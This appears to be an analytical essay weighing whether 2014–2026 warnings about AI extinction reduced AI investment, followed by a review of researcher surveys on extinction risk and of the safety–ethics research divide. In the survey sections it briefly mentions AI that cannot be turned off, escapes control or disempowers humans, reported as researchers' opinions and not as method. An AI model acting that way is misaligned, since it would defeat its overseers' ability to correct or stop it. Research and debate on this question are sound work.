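Governments sometimes cut funding for research because they fear it is dangerous. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Officials gave that danger as the reason for the halt, which lasted until December 2017. Atkinson never pointed to a comparable cut in AI research.

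Warnings have also persuaded some people to refuse to work on AI, which could slow research. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in the weeks after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. His team was developing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast, according to thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. But Google still has the budget for those chips and can hire someone else. Resignations like his deprive the industry of experienced people, but they are not evidence that funders are leaving.

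### Investment before and after the warnings

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives annual worldwide totals for AI investment. Its broadest measure, corporate investment, combines acquisitions, minority stakes, share offerings and private funding such as venture capital. Private funding alone is more relevant to the accusation, but the Index gives separate figures for it only from 2017. All sums are in billions of dollars.

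| Year | All corporate investment | Private funding | Prominent warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 19.0 | | Musk and Hawking (autumn) |
| 2015 | 25.4 | | Open letter (January) |
| 2016 | 33.8 | | |
| 2017 | 53.7 | 25.7 | |
| 2018 | 79.6 | 43.1 | |
| 2019 | 103.3 | 58.2 | |
| 2020 | 221.9 | 73.8 | |
| 2021 | 360.7 | 145.4 | |
| 2022 | 253.3 | 113.0 | |
| 2023 | 201.0 | 104.3 | Pause letter (March), extinction statement (May) |
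| 2024 | 253.0 | 151.5 | |
| 2025 | 581.7 | 344.7 | |
| 2026 | no total yet | no total yet | Staff letter (July), Coxon and Amodei (September) |

The warnings of 2014 and 2015 had no visible effect on funding. Corporate investment grew by 31% in 2014, 34% in 2015, 33% in 2016 and 59% in 2017. Start-up funding, counted separately in the World Economic Forum's *AI funding grew 592% in four years* (2019), started at just over $1 billion in the first quarter of 2015, and growth of 592% over four years is about 60% a year.

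The 2023 figures fit the accusation better, although the decline began before the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared that year. Corporate investment fell by 30% in 2022, when central banks were raising interest rates, and by another 21% in 2023, when private funding fell by 8%. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025) warns that interest rates, market sentiment and single large acquisitions can all change such figures regardless of what is happening in AI.

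The fall in private AI investment in 2023 was outside generative AI, while the warnings were mainly about large generative models such as GPT-4. Private funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold that year to $25.2 billion, which implies a little over $3 billion in 2022. Subtracting those sums from the totals leaves about $110 billion for every other kind of AI in 2022 and $79 billion in 2023, a fall of 28%. These figures are rough because the generative figure comes from an older count. Still, if fear had been driving investors away, they would probably not have moved their money into the systems that the letters were about.

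Figures for private funding leave out what the largest technology companies spend on themselves, much of which now goes into data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together reported a little over $20 billion of capital spending in their annual accounts for 2014 and about $150 billion for 2022. The total hardly changed in 2023, when Amazon was cutting back on warehouses, and then rose to about $230 billion in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) puts it at $410 billion for 2025, though that count may treat leased equipment differently. The headline's $725 billion is what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. Not all of this is for AI and most of it is not research in the ordinary sense, but companies cannot train frontier models without the data centres it pays for.

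Atkinson worried most about legislators, so federal research money is the best test of his prediction. It is also the hardest to track, because official definitions have changed. The White House counted about $1.1 billion of unclassified federal AI research in 2015 and estimated $1.2 billion for 2016. A later official series, which covers only non-defence agencies, rose from about $0.6 billion in fiscal 2018 to about $1.8 billion in fiscal 2023. Neither set of figures shows the shortage he predicted. The later series ends in the year of the pause letter, so it cannot show how legislators responded to the letter.

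Governments can also cut public science funding for reasons unrelated to fear of AI. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, which would have hurt many university computer scientists. The administration wanted to spare AI and did not suggest that it was too dangerous to fund.

### Anthropic's share offering

There is no full-year total for 2026 yet, but Anthropic's share offering is a useful case because the company asked the public for money two months after its chief executive called for a slowdown. The offering initially raised $81 billion, and the total rose to about $93.5 billion after the underwriters used their option to buy more shares. Anthropic (2026) says it received $91.6 billion of that and selling shareholders received the rest. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

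Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong despite the warnings. The company priced them at $83 in its initial public offering, above its target range of $70 to $78, and the price rose another 17% on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The private buyers are weaker evidence of general enthusiasm because they included Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft, which sell chips or computing power to AI companies and can expect some of their money back as orders.

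Other market news from that autumn fits the accusation better. The Nasdaq, a US stock exchange that lists many technology companies, fell by more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's debut. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion some had expected, and that OpenAI had lowered its own target to $1.25 trillion.

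Fear of extinction could have contributed to both, but people who follow the market gave other reasons. An analyst quoted by WGCU mentioned a possible bubble and doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) blamed high valuations, the cost of infrastructure and Huang's sudden resignation, which NVIDIA announced in November. The timing doesn't match closely either, since the fall began about a month after Coxon resigned. Anthropic was also still worth much more than before the warnings. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and the November price, excluding the new money, was roughly 40% higher.

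### What growth cannot show

Investment can grow quickly and still be lower than it would have been without the warnings. Suppose the warnings kept away 5% of the private money that would otherwise have gone to AI companies in 2025. Without them, the total would have been about $363 billion instead of $345 billion. The $18 billion loss would be enormous by most standards, but private funding would still have more than doubled in a year.

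The figures therefore rule out the collapse that Atkinson's "dry up" implies, but not a smaller loss. To detect one, researchers would have to compare investors who were exposed to a warning with investors who were not, or companies covered by a warning with similar companies that were not. Few people outside Anthropic can have expected Coxon's resignation, so economists could compare how the share prices of AI companies and other technology companies moved in the days after his posts spread. Researchers could also ask investors who turned down an AI company why they did so, since founders rarely learn the real reason.

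### Huang's complaint

Huang said on the No Priors podcast that "doomer" talk had done a lot of damage (*Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the “AI Bubble” Narrative*, released on 8 January 2026). Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026) quotes his fear that when 90% of the messages are pessimistic, "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer", as well as more productive and useful.

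Huang's claim did not fit overall investment at the time. Private funding had just grown by 127.5% in a year, and the four largest spenders were about to plan a 77% increase in capital spending. He may have meant ordinary firms that are nervous about using AI. Fear may limit how much firms use AI, but it isn't keeping many from using it at all. In a McKinsey survey cited by the Index, 88% of organisations used AI somewhere in their business in 2025, up from 78% the year before.

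His words also have a narrower meaning, that pessimism discourages investment in making AI safer. That would be a serious harm, but the totals above don't show whether it has happened, because they don't count safety separately. The Index puts governance in the same category as AI models and infrastructure. Donations for AI safety are a better guide, and they have grown quickly. Many of the donors give because they believe the warnings.

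Huang gave no example of an investor who had backed out, and his figure of 90% seems to be an impression. He also had an obvious interest, since every new data centre was a possible customer. One Slashdot reader unfairly translated his complaint as "It's not helpful to me to deny me more money", but a chip seller can be right about what frightens his customers. A better objection is that Huang said in the same interview that the end of the long, steady improvement in ordinary computer chips made a shift to Nvidia's kind of computing inevitable. If so, the warnings could not have reduced demand for his chips much.

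### Whether warnings attract investors

The opposite claim, that talk of extinction attracts investors, has the same weakness as the accusation. Investment in generative AI jumped in the year of the extinction statement, and Anthropic broke records after Amodei called for a slowdown, but both had simpler explanations. In 2023 it was ChatGPT. In 2026 it was Anthropic's growth, which would have attracted investors who had never heard of existential risk. According to its prospectus, the company's revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, an increase of 1,300%. The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year to the company rose from about 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 by September.

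If warnings attracted much investment, companies that warn should raise more than similar companies that do not. The Index casts doubt on this for most of the market. It lists $2.3 billion for Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, and $600 million for the robotics company Physical Intelligence, and neither needed a reputation for predicting catastrophe. OpenAI raised far more than either, $40 billion in a single round, but it also had far more customers. The claim that warnings attract money is strongest for the earliest AGI companies, which had no revenue and whose first backers included people worried about the risk. However, those backers wanted some control over a dangerous technology and were not simply impressed by how powerful it sounded.

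thezvi argues that companies which wanted to advertise through fear would not discourage their own staff from talking about it, and that the most worried employees would not feel they had to resign first. This is good evidence against a campaign in which everybody is supposed to join. It is weaker against a more careful one, because a company might want its chief executive to describe the danger in a polished essay and still be horrified by a researcher who does so on X.

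Kayser-Bril doubts that AI executives secretly agreed on a strategy. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked on politicians and journalists and kept telling it. That is plausible, but it explains influence over laws better than it explains investment, since fund managers can check revenue figures.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports some people's suspicion that company leaders call for a slower pace because they want to slow their huge spending on a race that nobody can win. This makes economic sense, since each company may spend more than it would like because its rivals do, and an agreement to slow down would relieve all of them at once. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier, so it had something to gain. But the theory doesn't explain why Amodei expressed the same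 fears in 2013, when he had no computing bill to pay. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that warnings are a way to attract money, because a company that plans to spend less has less need to raise it.

### How much money goes to AI safety

Critics often compare the money behind the warnings with the money for AI. In November, Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a manufactured campaign, citing the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture. She had documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. By her count, donors close to effective altruism, such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI.

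Her map of October 2026 gives a much larger figure, $2.879 billion. About 71% of it, or $2.04 billion, comes from Coefficient Giving, and the remaining $0.84 billion or so comes from other donors. The total combines money that donors have already paid with money they are expected to give. Because it isn't a yearly budget, dividing it by one year's investment exaggerates how much the safety groups have to spend.

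The rows of the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum for people seeking grants, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The estimates are rough. Some grants are counted twice because one funder passes money to another, and Coefficient's 2025 figure leaves out grants it did not publish. The 2026 forecast for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, $350 million, is double what it moved in the first half of the year.

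Set beside the capital spending of the four technology companies, the estimates look like this:

| Money for AI safety | Amount | One year's capital spending | Capital spending per dollar for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt's map, past and projected | $2.879 billion | $410 billion (2025) | about $140 |
| Weiss-Blatt's map, past and projected | $2.879 billion | $725 billion (2026, planned) | about $250 |
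| Funder bulletin, 2025 | $0.55 billion | $410 billion (2025) | about $750 |
| Funder bulletin, 2026, expected | $1.8 billion | $725 billion (2026, planned) | about $400 |

At the planned rate for 2026, the four companies would spend Weiss-Blatt's total in about a day and a half. This comparison makes the safety groups' claim to be poor look stronger than it is, because data centres also run search engines, shops and office software. The computing bills of the two leading AGI companies are a better comparison. Stanford HAI puts these at $16.3 billion for OpenAI and $6.8 billion for Anthropic in 2025, together about 42 times what the bulletin's donors gave that year. Both comparisons leave out the companies' own safety teams and the government institutes that test AI models.

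These ratios do not refute Weiss-Blatt's main complaint, that a few donors pay for many of the organisations that want AI regulated. The bulletin supports her on this, since Coefficient supplied nearly three-quarters of the bulletin's total for 2025, a slightly larger share than on her map. A small budget can also have a large effect in politics, where a report or a few policy advisers cost far less than a data centre. But the ratios do weaken the idea that safety donors are competing with AI developers for money, since all the money on the map would not pay for two days of the developers' construction.

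The donors also have different aims. The bulletin forecasts $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth comes from its large stake in OpenAI. Schmidt Sciences also funds safety research, but its wider AI programme focuses more on speeding up AI's capabilities. Tallinn's fund has priorities that would alarm most developers, including speed limits, veto committees and off-switches.

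Safety funding could soon become much larger. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, and that too few people are qualified to advise them. The post is a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving, which has a reason to make the opportunity sound large. The total also includes investments meant to earn a return, as well as gifts. If even a fifth of the money arrives, Weiss-Blatt's map will soon be out of date.

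### Who could lose while the total grows

Total funding can rise even when some small recipients lose money. In 2010 Ben Goertzel wanted about $5 million a year for an AGI project, roughly one part in 70,000 of the private money that AI companies received in 2025. If a warning had persuaded his only likely funder to withdraw, the project could have ended without changing any figure in the table.

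Start-ups do not seem to be short of funding. The number of newly funded AI companies rose by 71% in 2025, to 3,499, and the number of deals worth less than $50 million rose from 2,951 to 4,464. The money is more concentrated than these counts show. The average deal grew by 46%, to $66.5 million, and there were 28 deals above $1 billion, compared with 15 in 2024. A founder with a modest idea might well find it harder to interest investors who are looking for the next Anthropic, but that is because of the investors' enthusiasm for AI rather than fear of it.

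The effect of the warnings is harder to judge in Europe, where private AI investment grew by only 7% in 2025, compared with 160% in the United States. A handful of very large American companies took much of the new money, so Europe could have fallen behind even under identical rules because it had no company comparable to OpenAI. The warnings could also have contributed if they encouraged the European Union to regulate AI and regulation then put investors off, but Americans heard the same warnings, mostly in English and often from people in California.

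Academic groups are the most likely to lose money without anyone noticing. Federal funding for non-defence AI research was $1.8 billion in fiscal 2023, less than 2% of that year's private funding, so a university could lose grants even while total investment boomed. To find out whether warnings played any part, someone would have to follow individual applications, including those that failed, and compare projects that sounded like AGI with similar ones that did not. Reviewers' comments would show whether they rejected a project because they thought it was dangerous or because they doubted it would work, as the people Goertzel approached did.

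## What surveys and studies of the field show about the division

Researchers' opinions of the danger matter to anyone who needs a grant, because researchers usually review the applications. As early as 2009, four of 21 people at an AGI conference put the chance of a strongly negative outcome above 60%. This is evidence against the assumption, common in accounts of the conflict, that builders dismiss the risk and outsiders fear it. Larger surveys since 2022 give a better measure of how many published AI researchers take extinction seriously.

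### What chance AI researchers give to extinction

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, which surveys people who have published in leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four surveys, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The group ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The answers therefore predate the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

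*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces a question from the 2023 survey about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 2024 survey included a question about the same outcome.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered the question | 1,321 | 1,489 |
| Median answer | 5% | 10% |
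| Mean answer | 16.2% | 18% |

The median is the middle answer, so at least half of the 2024 respondents gave a chance of 10% or more. The means are higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the 2024 answers ranged from 1% at the 25th percentile to 25% at the 75th. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, which leaves outsiders without an expert consensus to rely on. The respondents all publish AI research, so the disagreement is within the profession.

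The median doubled in a little over a year, but this may not mean that many people changed their minds. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift can move the median from 5% straight to 10%. AI Impacts had also asked about extinction in several ways in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). For the question with the highest share, the median was therefore already at least 10%.

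### Whether the questions and funders bias the answers

Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that people will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. His objection to them is fair, but the extinction question in the table does not include that assumption.

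Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The question in the table does leave this open, so two people who both answer 10% may be imagining very different events, such as an engineered plague and a slow loss of political control. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully, and the survey did not ask them to justify their numbers.

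Other critics point to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruist organisations, including Open Philanthropy. Katja Grace, who leads the group, replied that there should be at least one survey on whether AI researchers consider extinction a concern. She also said that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. Her reply addresses doubts about the group's motives better than it addresses criticism of how the group words its surveys.

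A stronger defence is that the group has hardly changed its questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes them as nearly identical to those of 2022 and 2016, so it is unlikely that anyone rewrote them to produce more frightening results. However, any slant in the original wording would still be there.

The low response rate is a more serious problem than the funding. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers in 2023 and about 14% replied. In 2024 only about a tenth did. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, suspected that busy senior people were less likely to answer. She also criticised the group for leaving out the two main conferences on AI ethics. Grace and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. This is reassuring, but they could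 not compare respondents' opinions with those of people who did not reply.

If only a quarter of the researchers contacted in 2024 really put the risk at 10% or more, they must have been three times as likely to reply as everyone else for half of the respondents to give such an estimate. That would be a large difference, but self-selection can be strong. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023.

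### What researchers name when nobody mentions extinction

A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The team suggested no dangers and let the researchers answer in their own words. It then sorted 3,718 answers by hand, as Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* She did most of the coding and acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement.

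| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Slowing progress | 1.0% |

About the same share of respondents in universities and in industry named existential risk. This counts against the idea that people in industry dismiss the danger while academics fear it, though most people in industry do not work for an AGI company.

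Adding the answers about alignment and control, "advanced AI" and human disempowerment to those about existential risk brings the total to 10.4% at most, because one answer could belong to several categories. Even on this generous count, only a minority of researchers worried about extinction or loss of control. Only one in a hundred mentioned the developers' fear that progress might stall or pause. Another 4.0% were worried about regulation, a category that includes people who want more of it as well as people who want less.

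### How both results can be right

Only 3% of the researchers in the London survey named existential risk, while at least half of those in the AI Impacts survey gave extinction or something similarly bad a chance of 10% or more. These results are compatible because the first group said what worried them most and the second estimated the probability of a particular disaster. A researcher who is certain that criminals will misuse AI this year may well name misuse as her greatest worry, even if she also thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will one day end humanity.

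Karanam's title asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers, "Our survey suggests not". That answer goes too far, because respondents named only their greatest worry, so the survey cannot show how many would rank extinction second or third.

Still, the London result raises a doubt about the other survey. Anyone who firmly believed that AI had a 10% chance of ending humanity would probably mention it when asked what worried them most. Few did, which suggests that for many researchers the 10% is a rough guess they give when asked for a number, rather than a belief that affects their daily work. That fits Dietterich's suspicion that respondents had not analysed the risk carefully, though it does not show that the guess is too high.

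### What researchers know about the arguments

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics. Only 18 worked in industry and 10 in AI safety, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the study. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

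| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

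The paper's summary rounds the first result to 78%. That result is a weaker endorsement than it sounds, because people can agree that researchers should be concerned about a risk they consider small. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of participants must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated.

Safety researchers responded differently to most of these statements than academics and people in industry, whose answers were similar. People in industry were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time, but there were only 18 of them, so this could easily be chance. Field also asked when people should build AGI. Overall, 23% chose as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% "eventually, but not soon" and 7% never. Three-quarters of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", and none chose "never".

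Field sees two outlooks in the answers. Some people think of AI as a tool that its users will control, and others as an agent that may escape control. He also tested whether participants knew the vocabulary of AI safety, including instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The summary gives the share who had heard of the term as only 21%, which is too low. In the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had at most heard of it.

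People who knew the term were less likely to think that we can always turn an AI off. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the correlation was only −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Including safety researchers, who know the terms because of their jobs, would also produce a correlation.

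His experiment gives little support to the idea that scepticism comes from ignorance. He randomly gave participants one of four texts to read, three of them warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI. He then asked them to rate the statements again. Opinions hardly moved, and he found no clear difference between the texts. A short passage may be too little to change an expert's mind, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. Still, if sceptics lacked the arguments, reading Russell's should have made some difference.

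### Opinion after the warnings of 2026

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, a month after Coxon resigned, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Apparently drawing on the same survey, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development.

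About 30% of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29.1% expected it to be bad. With so few respondents, each figure could be wrong by about 10 percentage points through chance alone. The survey is also too different from earlier ones to show whether the events of September changed anyone's mind.

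In an MIT AI Risk Initiative report described in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts considered a less extreme disaster. They put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% without more safeguards. The report counts either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. A cyberattack could do $100 billion of damage without killing anyone, so this 10% is not comparable with the 10% in the AI Impacts survey.

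Evidence about the companies closest to AGI is less systematic. In the autumn of 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high, and said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

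SMARTmania notes that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews cannot show how common such fears are among the companies' staff. But the interviews and the July 2026 letter, which 1,171 employees signed, show that some of the people who fear AGI most are helping to build it, or did until recently.

### How the AI safety community works

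Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how people in the AI safety community come to share opinions, which surveys do not explain, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). They looked at the community's online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority) have merged into one community, where recruiting people and producing knowledge about AI support each other. Members have since moved into technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

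Their account helps explain why so many of the same people and donors appear on both sides of this conflict. It is also a reason for caution about agreement within the community, because people who read the same forums and take advice from the same mentors may not reach their conclusions independently, though this does not make those conclusions false. A study of one community cannot show that it is unusually closed, since AI start-ups also recruit through friends and share investors. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, point out that hardly any comparable research exists on the AI ethics community.

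### Whether safety and ethics researchers work together

AI ethics researchers complained in 2023 that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms, though experiments on the public found little sign of this. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined whether safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, and report that 83.1% of collaborations were within a single field.

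The 83.1% figure makes the gap look wider than it is. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own field. These two percentages produce exactly 83.1% overall if the calculation leaves out every author who has worked on both subjects, and those authors make up 51% of the 4,564 in the study. The finding therefore seems to be that researchers who work on only one of the subjects mostly write with others who work only on that subject.

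Their warning that the link between the fields is fragile needs similar care. They base it on the finding that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors joining safety to ethics. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the authors, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the way scientists collaborate in general, with a few very well-connected people. There is better evidence of a gap between the fields. Chains of five collaborations or fewer connect 16.9% of the pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

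The study measures only co-authorship, so it cannot show whether the two groups read each other's work. It also leaves out preprints and blog posts, where much safety research first appears.

To compare AI ethics and AI safety research, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints, by the risks and remedies they discuss. The two fields share many concerns. Researchers in both want to understand how AI systems reach their decisions, distrust the usual benchmarks, and think that governance is inadequate. But they often approach the same problem differently. For example, safety researchers worry that people will misuse openly released models, while ethics researchers are more interested in who should be accountable for them.

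The two authors also used a language model to judge how far each paper engages with the other field. They class 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. But their scoring does not measure intent, so a paper on fairness in lending that has no reason to mention rogue AI would count as disengaged. Most of the 95.4% probably reflects ordinary specialisation.

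Only 32 papers rejected the other field's approach outright, 26 of them from AI ethics, so the quarrel visible in newspapers and on social media takes up very little of the research literature. Nearly twice as many papers, 59, tried to connect the two fields' problems. These numbers depend partly on the model's judgement. When the authors scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was at first only moderate. It became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

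Of the 163 papers that did more than mention the other field in passing, about one in seven discussed how competition between developers affects safety. These papers largely agree that racing undermines precautions. They disagree mainly about whether companies and governments could credibly promise to cooperate, the same question that divides supporters and opponents of a slowdown.

Neither study covers the division between people who make AI more capable and people who try to make it safe. Navaie (2026) gives one reason to expect a difference in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, arguing that capability researchers have to show what a system can do, while safety researchers have to show that certain failures will not happen. Researchers could use Roytburg and Miller's method to find out how often the two groups write papers together, but they would first have to decide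 how to count papers on work that makes systems both safer and more capable.
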